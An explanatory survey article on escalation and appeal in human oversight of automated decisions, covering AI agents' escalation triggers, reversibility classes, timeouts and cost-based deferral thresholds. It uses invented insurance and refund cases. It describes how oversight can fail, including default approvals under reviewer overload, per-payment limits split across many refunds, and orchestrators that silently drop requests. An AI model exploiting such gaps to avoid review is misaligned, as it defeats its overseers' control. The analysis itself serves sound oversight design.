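# Escalation and appeal procedures in human oversight of automated AI decisions

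## What escalation, appeal and arbitration mean

Escalation and appeal are two ways of bringing a person into a decision that an automated system makes. Escalation passes a decision, before or while it takes effect, to someone with more authority or information. In an appeal, an affected person asks someone to reconsider a decision already made and possibly reverse it. Both matter wherever software helps decide who gets a benefit, a job, a loan or a medical treatment. Both also relate to human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. The paper lists escalating a decision as one such intervention, along with correcting an output or halting a process. Appeals come from outside this oversight, from people who usually know nothing about the system except its result.

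### An invented insurance claim

Anna Weiss, an invented patient, is recovering from surgery on a broken hip. Her hospital asks her employer's health plan to pay for twenty days in a rehabilitation facility. The insurer that runs the plan uses a program to sort such requests. The program classes the stay as not medically necessary and estimates a 62% probability that this is right. The insurer lets the program act alone only at 90% or above, so the request goes to an employee, Mark Hale. A second program, which checks requests against doctors' notes, recommends payment. Hale looks at both results and refuses payment. Weiss contests the refusal, but another employee upholds it. She then takes the case to a reviewer outside the company, whose ruling the insurer has to follow.

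The people are made up, but the setting is real. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes how private insurers in Medicare, the US public health programme mainly for older people, refused patients care after a hospital stay.

### Who starts it, when, and who has the last word

| | Who starts it | When | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
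| Escalation | The system, under a rule that people set beforehand, or a member of staff | Before or while the decision takes effect | The person who receives the decision |
| Appeal | The affected person | After the decision | The organisation in an internal appeal, an outside body in an external one |
| Arbitration | The parties to a dispute, or a rule that sends disputes onward | Once two parties disagree | The arbiter |

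Weiss's case was escalated because the system's estimated probability of being right, 62%, fell below the insurer's escalation threshold. Below that threshold, a system escalates a decision instead of acting on it. Someone had to build that step into the system. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, warns against assuming that systems hand unusual cases to people. A system can register high uncertainty and still act if its designers gave it no explicit way to defer.

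An escalation path is the full route an escalated decision takes. It needs a trigger, a recipient, the information to send along, a time limit, a default outcome if nobody answers in time, and a way back into the workflow. The default outcome is easy to overlook. If Weiss's request is automatically refused after two days without an answer, a backlog in Hale's queue leads to refusals that no person made.

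Appeals have levels, and who has the final say depends on the level. The US government page *How to appeal an insurance company decision* distinguishes an internal appeal, in which the insurer reviews its own decision, from an external review, in which an independent third party has the final say. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposes Australian administrative law as a model for appeals against algorithms. Under that law, the levels also differ in what they can order. A merits review considers the facts, law and policy, and can replace the old decision with a new one. A court can only consider whether the process was lawful and, if it was not, tell the original decision maker to decide again. If Weiss won in court, the decision maker might refuse again, with proper reasons this time.

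A successful appeal can be useless if the decision comes too late. Under the US rule on employee benefit plans, in the eCFR (the federal government's online code of regulations), a health plan with a single appeal stage has up to 30 days to answer an appeal about care the patient has not yet received, or 72 hours if the care is urgent. Weiss needs a bed for twenty days, so under the 30-day limit she could win after her stay would have ended.

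Contesting a decision is also different from trying again. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates contestation, where the person thinks the decision is wrong, from what computer scientists call recourse, where the person accepts the decision as correct and wants to know what to change to get a better one. A letter inviting Weiss to return with a new physiotherapy assessment offers her recourse. To contest the refusal, she needs grounds for demanding its withdrawal, for instance that the program used a mobility score from before her operation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that gives a person such grounds.

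Legal arbitration depends on consent. *What is Arbitration?*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, describes a procedure in which the parties agree to submit a dispute to one or more arbitrators, who make a binding decision. Programs cannot consent, so automated systems need a looser definition. Here, an arbiter is a third party (a person, body or machine) that neither side controls and whose ruling ends the dispute. Hale is the arbiter between the two programs, but he is not an arbiter between Weiss and the insurer, because the insurer pays his salary. The outside reviewer is an arbiter between Weiss and the insurer, even though Weiss had a right to the review and did not need the insurer's agreement.

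Instead of an arbiter for its programs, the insurer could have used a precedence rule, which sets in advance whose instruction prevails when two conflict. For example, a recommendation to pay could always override a recommendation to refuse. Disagreements that involve people are harder to settle that way. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for a documented tie-breaker when two human overseers disagree, or when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence, with escalation to senior management if necessary.

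### Before the action, during it, or afterwards

Hale approved the refusal before it took effect. The insurer could instead have let refusals go out automatically after two hours unless he stopped them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in the first position a gate and a person in the second a switch; the more common names are human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". The two jobs may look the same on a busy screen, but if Hale goes to lunch, requests wait for him when he is a gate and refusals go out without him when he is a switch. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two arrangements, although an older scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels, five and six, as if they differed only in degree.

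The third position is review after the decision. A supervisor who reads a sample of last month's refusals can move the threshold or have engineers retrain the program, but by then Weiss has already received her refusal letter. This differs from real-time monitoring because the reviewer can no longer stop the decision, however soon the review happens. If the insurer held every refusal until a Friday meeting, the people at the meeting could still stop hers, so Baum and Laux would class that as real-time monitoring with a delay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewing only aggregate performance reveals individual harm late, and recommends keeping a person in the loop for decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people. But late review can reveal patterns that Hale, reading one file at a time, would probably miss, such as the program refusing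 hip patients twice as often as knee patients with the same needs.

Baum and Laux deny that approval beforehand amounts to oversight by itself, though it sounds like the strictest of these arrangements. They argue that a person whose click the process requires is part of the process, whereas an overseer stands outside it, prepared and able to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows the same account and concludes that an approval step that people click through as a matter of routine provides no oversight. The disagreement is partly about words, since a careful approver does stop bad decisions, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. But they seem right to worry that somebody whose job is to keep requests moving has a reason to approve them. They propose either a separate overseer higher up or a design that shows approvers where their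 judgement differs from independent benchmarks.

### What a reviewer needs

Wherever the reviewer sits, the review is worth little without authority, information, time and independence.

Authority means that the reviewer can change the outcome without suffering for it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the formal power to change the result. But the EDPS reports that they had too much work and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Hale would also lack authority in this sense if his bonus depended on how many files he closed.

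Hale can assess the first program's result only if he has the doctors' notes, the 62% estimate, and some account of why the second program reached the opposite result. If his screen shows only "not medically necessary," he can do little except agree. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build, defend and test software, proposes testing whether reviewers have enough information by auditing the decision records for missing fields.

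Time is the easiest of the four to measure. The same paper compares the median time that reviewers take with the time they have. If a careful reading of a rehabilitation request takes fifteen minutes, a reviewer can read 32 in an eight-hour shift. If Hale has 120 in his queue, he has four minutes for each. When the window is too short for a competent reviewer, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes removing the action from the approval queue and letting it run within limits that people set beforehand. That may suit a software test, but for refusals of medical care, hiring more reviewers seems better.

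Reviewers can be independent to different degrees. For appeals in US employer health plans, the eCFR rule requires a reviewer who does not defer to the first refusal and is neither the person who made it nor that person's subordinate. If the refusal depended on a medical judgement, the reviewer must also consult a health professional who had no part in it. Another employee of the same insurer can meet these requirements. Independent review goes further because the reviewer is outside the organisation that made the decision. For reviews inside an organisation, ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, calls for independence that is visible in job descriptions and reporting lines. Independence from the machine also matters. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would return the same decision, and it generally would if it used the same program and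 inputs.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) divides the subject differently, into causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two correspond roughly to authority and information. Fitting intentions are a useful addition, because a reviewer with full powers and plenty of time still protects nobody if he does not care whether Weiss gets her bed. Time and independence cannot make Hale care, but they make it easier for him to act if he does.

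### Calibration, automation bias and approval fatigue

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the insurer's program is well calibrated, about 62% of the answers it gives with 62% confidence are right. Escalation by threshold depends on this match. If the program issues 1,000 refusals alone at a stated confidence of 95%, about 50 are wrong if it is well calibrated. If it is really right only 80% of the time, 200 are wrong, and none of them reaches Hale because the stated confidence was high. But even a perfectly calibrated program can be useless for choosing which requests to escalate, as it would be if it gave every request 62% confidence and was right 62% of the time.

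Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Hale had such evidence, since the second program recommended payment. His agreement with the first program does not prove bias, because he may have read the notes and found the refusal justified, but the record looks the same either way. If he accepted the result mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as in effect automated, regardless of who signed it. Reviewers can counter this bias by writing down their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which is one of the conditions in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The organisation can then count how often the judgements and recommendations differ.

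Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval accumulate. It can affect even a reviewer who has no particular faith in machines, because the number and pace of the requests cause it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software in which AI agents carry out tasks largely by themselves, warns that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. If the insurer raises its threshold from 90% to 99% to be cautious, Hale receives more files and gives each one less attention. Past some point, he may catch fewer errors in total. Suggestions in the EDPS checklist include a maximum workload per shift, rotation between tasks, and planted anomalies to keep reviewers alert. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in use.

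### Kinds of evidence

Design documents and legal texts set out what should happen. They are the best source for who holds which power, but a poor guide to whether anyone uses it, as the Polish employment offices showed. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as which threshold costs least if the human reviewer is always right. Those assumptions may be false even when the derivation is correct.

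Experiments can isolate a cause because the researchers decide who sees what. They are less realistic, though, because participants often judge made-up cases for a short time, with nobody's health at stake. Trials and hospital records come from real wards, but a hospital that introduces an escalation procedure may change its training or staffing in the same months, which makes it hard to tell what caused the effect. Records also contain only what staff had time to write down.

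Accident investigations reconstruct a failure in great detail, sometimes second by second. Because they begin with accidents, they provide little information about the times the same procedure worked. Public inquiries share this limitation, and they also rely partly on the memories of officials who have reputations to protect.

Appeal statistics are the easiest to misread because the overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, not the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose the insurer issues 1,000 refusals, 20 patients appeal and 16 win. The overturn rate is 80%, but even if every appeal ruling was right, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 16 to 996, because nobody reviewed the other 980. Some of those patients may have agreed with the refusal. Others may not have known how to appeal, a reason Lyons and colleagues report from a survey of social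 media users. Appeals also arrive one at a time, and a bias in the algorithm may not be visible in any single case.

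## How escalation paths are designed for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually based on a large language model, that works through a task in several steps and acts by calling other software. A refund agent might look up an order, read the complaint, choose an amount and instruct the payment system to send it. Designers have to decide at which steps an agent stops for a person, and what happens next. Several published their designs in 2026, but *Agent-Native Applications* reports that there is no commonly adopted protocol for pausing an agent, showing a reviewer the context, recording the decision and resuming the work.

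These documents describe how escalation is meant to work but don't show how well it works. In the 150 test runs of the prototype in *Agent-Native Applications*, a script approved every request for human review. The runs showed that software can pause, request review and resume, but they could not show what a person would have decided or how long the decision would have taken.

### What makes an agent stop

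Low confidence is the most obvious trigger. Under *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, an agent asks for help when its confidence in its next action falls below a set threshold. This works only if the agent is well calibrated. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how uncertainty can go unnoticed in a long task when the agent fills a gap with an assumption and builds later steps on it, leaving no record of what it did not know and no opportunity for someone to step in.

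Other triggers do not depend on the agent's estimate of itself. *A2H* also requires the agent to make a request before irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, and when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its permitted steps. A spending limit is simpler, because software can check the amount on an order without judging whether the purchase is sensible. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents while they run, gives the example of an agent that must stop before issuing any purchase order of €50,000 or more.

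Designs differ on what should happen when an agent lacks authority. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes escalating any action that a rule categorically prohibits. *SARC* blocks such actions and escalates only those that a person may allow. Blocking seems better for real prohibitions, since a tired reviewer might approve a forbidden action if it were escalated. But an agent can also lack authority for an action that no rule forbids. If only a manager can grant a certain refund, for example, the request should go to the manager.

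Instructions can also conflict. For example, a shop's policy may allow refunds for 30 days when its latest advertisement promised 60. A rule set in advance could determine which instruction takes precedence. Without one, the case fits another trigger in *Think Before You Act*, genuine uncertainty about whether an action is permissible.

Neither that paper's list of triggers nor the one in *A2H* includes a customer's request to speak to a person. This omission is odd because the customer may be the only one who knows that the agent has misunderstood the complaint.

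The trigger's location in the software also matters. In UiPath's *Escalations*, the documentation for a commercial agent-building product, the developer writes a prompt describing when escalation is appropriate. A prompt can cover situations that can't be written as a formula, but the agent decides whether its case fits. For example, an agent that overlooks the prompt will make a payment without asking unless something else blocks the payment tool. *SARC* describes a strict rule that exists only in a prompt as an aspiration, and recommends enforcing it in the tool or outside the agent.

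Some warning signs need interpretation. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) gives the example of unexpected chains of actions, which ordinary alerts miss because every step may run without an error. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends fixed rules for exact violations, AI judges for questions of context, and a person for the final verdict. Jarmak adds that this ordering comes from one practitioner's account and that nobody has measured it independently.

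### A combined rule, applied to refunds

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, combines three triggers. The agent escalates if

*p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or cost > *B*,

where *p* is the estimated probability of success, *τ* is the escalation threshold and *B* is the amount the agent may spend on its own.

Suppose a furniture shop sets *τ* at 90% and *B* at €200. It counts bank transfers as irreversible because it cannot take the money back without the customer's help. It treats store credit as reversible because it can cancel the credit until the customer spends it.

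| Request | Estimated chance that the refund is right | Refund | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp arrived broken, photo attached | 97% | €40 store credit | Pays |
| Lamp missing, but the courier recorded a delivery | 70% | €40 store credit | Escalates: low confidence |
| Chair returned | 96% | €90 bank transfer | Escalates: irreversible |
| Sofa never shipped | 99% | €1,200 store credit | Escalates: over the limit |

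Any one condition is enough to send a refund to a person, so the sofa refund is escalated even at 99% confidence. But because each condition is checked separately, the agent can escalate a refund with a smaller expected loss than one it pays alone. The missing lamp and the sofa each carry an expected loss of €12 (30% of €40 and 1% of €1,200), and both go to a person. The agent pays a €190 refund at 91% confidence alone, although the expected loss is €17.10 (9% of €190).

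*Act or Escalate?* (2026) sets the confidence an agent needs to act without review at one minus the ratio of the review's cost to the cost of an error. If a review costs €4 and a wrong refund costs its full amount, the threshold is 90% for a €40 refund and about 98% for a €190 one. An agent whose confidence falls between the two would issue the smaller refund and send the larger one to a person.

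The spending limit also has a gap if it applies to each payment separately. Ten refunds of €190 to the same customer total €1,900, but none exceeds the limit. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that recalculates risk while the agent works. The system rates creating one support ticket as low risk and creating 50 in a batch as medium risk, but it requires approval only for high risk and above, so the batch still runs without approval.

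Roitman also advises escalating tasks outside the agent's defined scope and cases that trigger a safety rule, but the formula has no term for either. Some gaps become visible only once an agent is in use. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a company may recognise the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

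### Which actions the agent can undo

The combined rule treats reversibility as a yes-or-no question. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead uses five classes and suggests a default policy for each. The last column applies them to the furniture shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | Reading an order |
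| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state, before any outsider sees the change | Act, then notify | Correcting an internal note |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Issuing store credit |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Sending a bank transfer |
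| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone | E-mailing a customer |

The e-mail belongs in R4 because deleting it does not make the customer forget it. Under the suggested policy, someone would have to authorise a routine apology, while €150 in store credit could come out of a pre-approved budget. The classes measure only whether recovery is possible, so the policy can look backwards if the aim is to prevent serious harm. Waghmare and Sufi do not intend the classes to replace a separate assessment of severity.

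They also warn that having a refund or delete function does not guarantee that an action can be undone. For example, store credit is no longer easy to cancel once the customer has spent it. In all eight of their file trials where someone else had done later work, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased that work.

The classes leave room for disagreement. One of the two authors, working mostly from AI suggestions, rated 148 tools and matched the project's draft labels on only 75. On recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, the scheme would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, nine more than a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In all 29 attacks that the team could trace to a harmful action, the scheme caught that action, while the simpler rule caught it in 18. That difference depends entirely on treating visits to web pages as a possible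 leak. Waghmare and Sufi state that these results do not show that the scheme reduces harm in real use.

### Who receives the decision

UiPath offers six ways to choose a recipient:

- a fixed user
- the member of a group with the fewest pending tasks
- everyone in a group, any of whom can claim the task
- the members of a group in rotation
- an e-mail address or group name that the developer supplies
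- whoever the agent selects from a written description

If the agent cannot find a valid recipient, the product creates the task without assigning it to anyone. This avoids sending a customer's details to the wrong person, but somebody has to look for unassigned tasks. A task sent to a whole group can also go unhandled because each member expects another to take it.

Jarmak therefore wants every flag to have a named decision owner. Without one, a flag is only a notification that people can leave unread or pass between teams while the task stays suspended. Responsibility is also unusually easy to dispute when agents are involved. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* lists four candidates for responsibility after a harmful action: the model, the author of the prompt, the owner of the tool's specification and the manager who approved. If the shop wrongly pays €1,200 for a sofa,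 the support team can blame the prompt and the engineers can blame the refund policy.

Naming the shop's refunds manager as owner prevents that argument only if she can actually reject or reduce a refund. Jarmak suggests testing this by sending a real rejection through the escalation path.

In some designs, an agent's request for human input goes to another program first. In *Agent-Native Applications*, that program is the orchestrator, which coordinates the agents and decides whether a person sees the request. The orchestrator may itself run on a language model. This design can keep trivial questions away from busy people, but it can also block important ones. For example, an agent's well-founded question about a refund may never reach anyone, and the refunds manager would not know that the agent had asked.

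The same design has a stronger route for actions that must be reviewed under its specification, because a separate component intercepts them and sends them to a person. For other actions, the shop could log the requests that the orchestrator dismissed and have the manager read a sample.

### What the message contains

*A2H* specifies that an agent's message to a person should give the reason for the request, the context, and what the person needs to do. In *Think Before You Act*, the message contains the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation, and the agent's reasoning. Naming the rule lets a manager reviewing a sofa refund, for example, see at once whether it was escalated because of the amount or because of doubts about the customer's story.

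Jarmak, who runs a group of coding agents, has stricter requirements. Each message must include the outcome at stake, a question the reader can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation, and the reason the system cannot decide. For the sofa, the message could be: "Refund €1,200 for a sofa the warehouse never shipped? I recommend yes. You can also reduce or refuse it. I can't decide because the amount is over €200." Jarmak has not measured whether such messages save attention or help catch more errors.

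A short message still needs supporting evidence. In UiPath's product, the agent fills in the fields on the reviewer's form from its own context, so the form can look sound even when the agent is wrong. If the agent has misread the courier's record, the manager needs to see the record itself as well as the agent's summary. A risk score alone is worse because, as Jarmak notes, the reviewer must either repeat the investigation or trust the score.

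### Pausing the task

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines "escalate" as an operation with three inputs: the current state of the agent's work, the context of the escalation, and the authority that should decide. That authority can be a person, an agent with more permissions, or an external workflow. The system registers the case as pending and suspends the agent until a reply arrives. In this architecture, a reasoning plane makes the decision, and four other planes enforce it across the network, identities, devices and data.

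An agent has to pause for review while its action can still be stopped. Tallam divides an agent's work into seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. The fifth, when the agent's call leaves the system, is the last chance to stop the action without having to compensate for it afterwards. For the chair refund, that is the moment before the bank receives the transfer. After that, a reviewer can only ask the customer for the money back.

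Designers also have to decide how much of an agent's work to pause while a person reviews a decision. If a shop's refund agent stops completely while a sofa refund is under review, customers with broken lamps wait unnecessarily. If only the payment stops, the agent might email the customer that the money is on its way, which makes a later refusal much harder. Jarmak recommends specifying which later actions the agent may not take while a decision is pending. In the shop's case, these should include making promises to the customer.

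### If nobody answers

In *SARC*'s purchasing example, a large order waits up to 600 seconds for a procurement manager to decide, and the system refuses it if nobody does. The paper ties such limits to how long someone can still undo an action without the costs growing. But this order has not been sent yet, so there is nothing to undo, and the 600 seconds is only a maximum wait that the company chooses.

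Whether ten minutes is enough depends on staffing. Suppose the furniture shop's agent escalates 120 refunds in an eight-hour day and a reviewer needs six minutes for each. One reviewer can clear 80 a day, so the backlog grows by 40 a day. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates teams of people and agents, likewise adds new escalations to the backlog and subtracts those that people resolve. In the simulation, agents also escalate more often as shortcuts and flaws accumulate in the software.

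Two reviewers can handle 20 escalations an hour, which is enough for the 15 the shop receives. The average wait is about eight minutes under the standard queueing formula that *SARC* uses, which assumes random arrivals and varying review times. If a stricter threshold raises escalations to 19 an hour, the average wait grows to about 56 minutes, even though the reviewers still have enough capacity. Even at 15 an hour, about 28% of cases would wait longer than ten minutes without a time limit. With a ten-minute limit, many of those cases would get the default outcome instead of a reviewer's decision.

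*SARC* requires an unanswered request to be treated as a refusal. This makes sense for large purchases because the company can usually place the order later. Refusal is dangerous where doing nothing causes harm, as it would for Weiss. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026), a design for responding to security alerts, gives the example of a policy that requires approval before the system contains a medium-risk event. If the administrator is asleep and the unanswered request counts as a refusal, an intruder stays connected until morning. For emergencies, Jarmak suggests a bypass that records who used it, why, and how far the exception went.

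Approval by default keeps work moving, but it removes human review when reviewers are overloaded. Someone seeking a fraudulent refund could submit the request overnight or flood the queue first. Approval by default is defensible for class R1 actions, which the agent could have taken before notifying anyone.

Developers can also end up with automatic approval by accident. In Roitman's sample code, a tool marked as needing approval runs without it if the developer has not connected an approval function.

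Waiting initially avoids both a wrong payment and a wrong refusal. Tallam's "escalate" operation has no time limit, although the related "pause" has an optional one and "defer" has a deadline. In Roitman's code, a tool call times out after 30 seconds, but a request for approval can wait forever. An indefinite wait is harmless for an internal note, but a customer waiting for a refund may miss the deadline for disputing the charge with her bank while the shop's records still show the case as pending. It would usually be better to send the case to a second named owner after a fixed time, and to refuse or approve it automatically only if that person does not answer either.

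The record should show when an outcome resulted from a default. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, want systems to distinguish a deliberate refusal to decide from silence, a timeout or a technical failure. Otherwise, a month of default refusals could look like the decisions of a strict manager when nobody was reading the queue.

### The reply and what follows

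In UiPath's product, the developer specifies for each possible answer whether the agent continues or ends its task. Tallam allows more varied replies, such as changing the proposed action, letting the agent continue with fewer permissions, making it wait until a condition is met, or returning it to an earlier state. The refunds manager could therefore reduce the sofa refund to €900 without rejecting it and starting again.

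When a reviewer changes an agent's proposed action, the new version may need another check. Shahid and colleagues describe a support case in which an agent proposes a credit above a policy limit. The reviewer changes the amount, but the new figure exceeds a second limit, so the case goes to another reviewer before a different agent pays. *SARC* repeats the same checks on any action that a person has edited. Without these repeated checks, a reviewer who types €9,000 instead of €900 could bypass all of the shop's limits.

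Approvals can also become outdated. If the manager approves the sofa refund on Friday and the warehouse finds and ships the sofa on Saturday, an agent that resumes on Monday should not issue the refund. Jarmak recommends that designers specify how the system rejects an outdated approval. The shop could record the state of the order with each approval and ask the manager again if the order has changed.

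Even a validly approved action can fail, for instance because of a firewall error, so the security design recommends recording the administrator's decision separately from the technical result. For the shop, if a bank transfer fails, the refund should appear as approved but still needing payment.

UiPath also lets developers store answers so that the agent can reuse them in comparable cases without asking again. This could spare the refunds manager from answering the same question repeatedly. But if she once granted €300 out of sympathy, or made a mistake, the agent could repeat that decision for other customers, and those cases would never appear in her queue.

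## Mathematical models of when to escalate

The furniture shop's 90% threshold was a round number. A designer can set a better one by calculating it from the costs of reviews and errors. The simplest models assume a reviewer who is always right, always available and never tired. Dropping those assumptions changes the best threshold, sometimes by a lot.

### Chow's reject option

The basic idea comes from pattern recognition, which sorts inputs such as images into classes. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when such a system should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, *c* for declining, and 0 for a right answer. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − *p*, so the system should decline when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is below 1 − *c*.

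*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. With *c* = 0.2, a program that sorts claims into "pay" and "refuse" answers "pay" if the probability that the claim is valid is above 80%, answers "refuse" if it is below 20%, and gives no answer in between. It treats a claim at 88% the same as one at 96%, so it doesn't need precise probabilities as long as it puts each claim on the correct side of both thresholds.

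Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with *c*. Suppose *c* rises from 0.10 to 0.11. The cases that the system now starts to answer each have a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong. If they make up 5% of all cases, they add about half a percentage point to the error rate. Adding up these increases as *c* rises from zero gives the total error rate without checking any answers.

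These models depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and escalations when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An insurer could, for example, require more confidence to refuse a claim automatically than to pay one.

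### A threshold from two costs

Similar reasoning explains the cost-based threshold that *Act or Escalate?* sets for AI agents. A review costs c_l, mostly the reviewer's time. A wrong action costs c_w, which is larger, and a correct action costs nothing. If the agent escalates, the cost is c_l whatever happens. If it acts, the average cost is (1 − *p*) × c_w. Escalating is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − *p*) × c_w, which is the same as *p* < 1 − c_l/c_w.

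This is Chow's rule with *c* equal to c_l/c_w. If an error costs 4 times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it costs 20 times as much, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. The table gives the average cost of acting as a multiple of the cost of a review, so the agent should escalate wherever the figure is above 1.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Acting at 70% | Acting at 90% | Acting at 97% |
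|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reviews | 75% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 20 reviews | 95% | 6 | 2 | 0.6 |

No threshold does better than 1 − c_l/c_w. Raising the threshold slightly from *τ* sends cases with a probability of *τ* to the reviewer. Each of them adds c_l in review costs and saves (1 − *τ*) × c_w in expected error costs. When *τ* is below 1 − c_l/c_w, the saving is larger, so raising the threshold reduces the total cost. Above that point, each further case costs more to review than it saves. Another threshold can do equally well only if no cases fall between the two.

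The threshold depends on whose costs are counted, which the formula doesn't specify. The insurer's 90% threshold in Anna Weiss's case implies that an error costs as much as ten reviews. Suppose a review costs €30 and a wrong refusal costs the insurer €60 on average, because few patients appeal. An insurer that counted only its own costs would set the threshold at 50%. If it also counted harm to the patient and put the total at €3,000, it would set the threshold at 99%.

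### What overconfidence does to the threshold

Suppose the agent overestimates its probability of being right by a fixed amount *μ*. When the true probability is *p*, the agent estimates *p* + *μ* and escalates only if that estimate is below the threshold. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold for the true probability by *μ*. If the agent is overconfident by ten percentage points, a 75% threshold is effectively 65%, and a 95% threshold is effectively 85%.

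The damage from overconfidence grows with the cost of an error. If the true probability of being correct is 65% and an error costs as much as 4 reviews, acting costs an average of 1.4 reviews, 0.4 more than escalating. If the probability is 85% and an error costs as much as 20 reviews, acting costs an average of 3 reviews, 2 more than escalating. The largest expected loss on any one case is *μ* × c_w, so the same overconfidence does five times as much damage when errors cost five times as much.

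An underconfident agent escalates cases that don't need review. Suppose an agent escalates whenever it estimates its chance of being right at below 95%. If it understates that chance by ten percentage points, it escalates every case, because it gives even a certain case an estimate of 90%. A designer could correct a constant bias by adjusting every estimate by the same amount, but the biases measured in language models vary between models and tasks.

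### Learning to defer to a fallible reviewer

The cost threshold treats the reviewer as always right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the system also takes account of how good the reviewer is at each kind of case. For example, a program that looks for melanoma may do badly on tumours without pigment, but it should not pass those cases to a doctor who is even worse at them. Similarly, if a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased program should pass on fewer of that group's cases. The paper proves that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is constant.

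If reviews are free and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is simple. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the system should defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the system. Review costs are easy to add. Let *q* be the reviewer's probability of being right. Escalating then costs c_l + (1 − *q*) × c_w, and the threshold becomes

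*q* − c_l/c_w.

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time lowers the 75% threshold to 65% and the 95% threshold to 85%. The agent that was overconfident by ten points already has these effective thresholds, so it would escalate the right cases by luck. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time and an error counts as much as 4 reviews, the threshold is 45%. On a question with two possible answers, a calibrated agent's best guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so it should never escalate to this reviewer.

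The system has to learn *q* from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The training data contain the correct answer and the expert's answer for each past case. Training raises the score of the correct answer, and also the score of "defer" if the expert was right. The trained system defers when "defer" gets the highest score.

Mozannar and Sontag also explain why it can be a mistake to train the system first and add the reviewer later. Suppose there are two groups of cases, the reviewer is perfect on the larger one, and the model is too simple to fit both. A model trained on all the cases would probably do badly on both groups. One trained together with the reviewer can leave the larger group to the reviewer and specialise in the smaller.

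These models usually assume that the choice of cases does not affect how well the reviewer handles them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found evidence against this. They first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class, so a reviewer may see a very lopsided selection.

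The team then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images into two classes. Participants whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than participants with a more balanced set. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that long runs of the same answer made people doubt their judgement, though this explanation rests on exploratory analysis. If the effect holds for professional reviewers, *q* depends partly on the escalation rule, so a designer cannot measure it once and then choose a threshold.

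### Reviewers with a backlog

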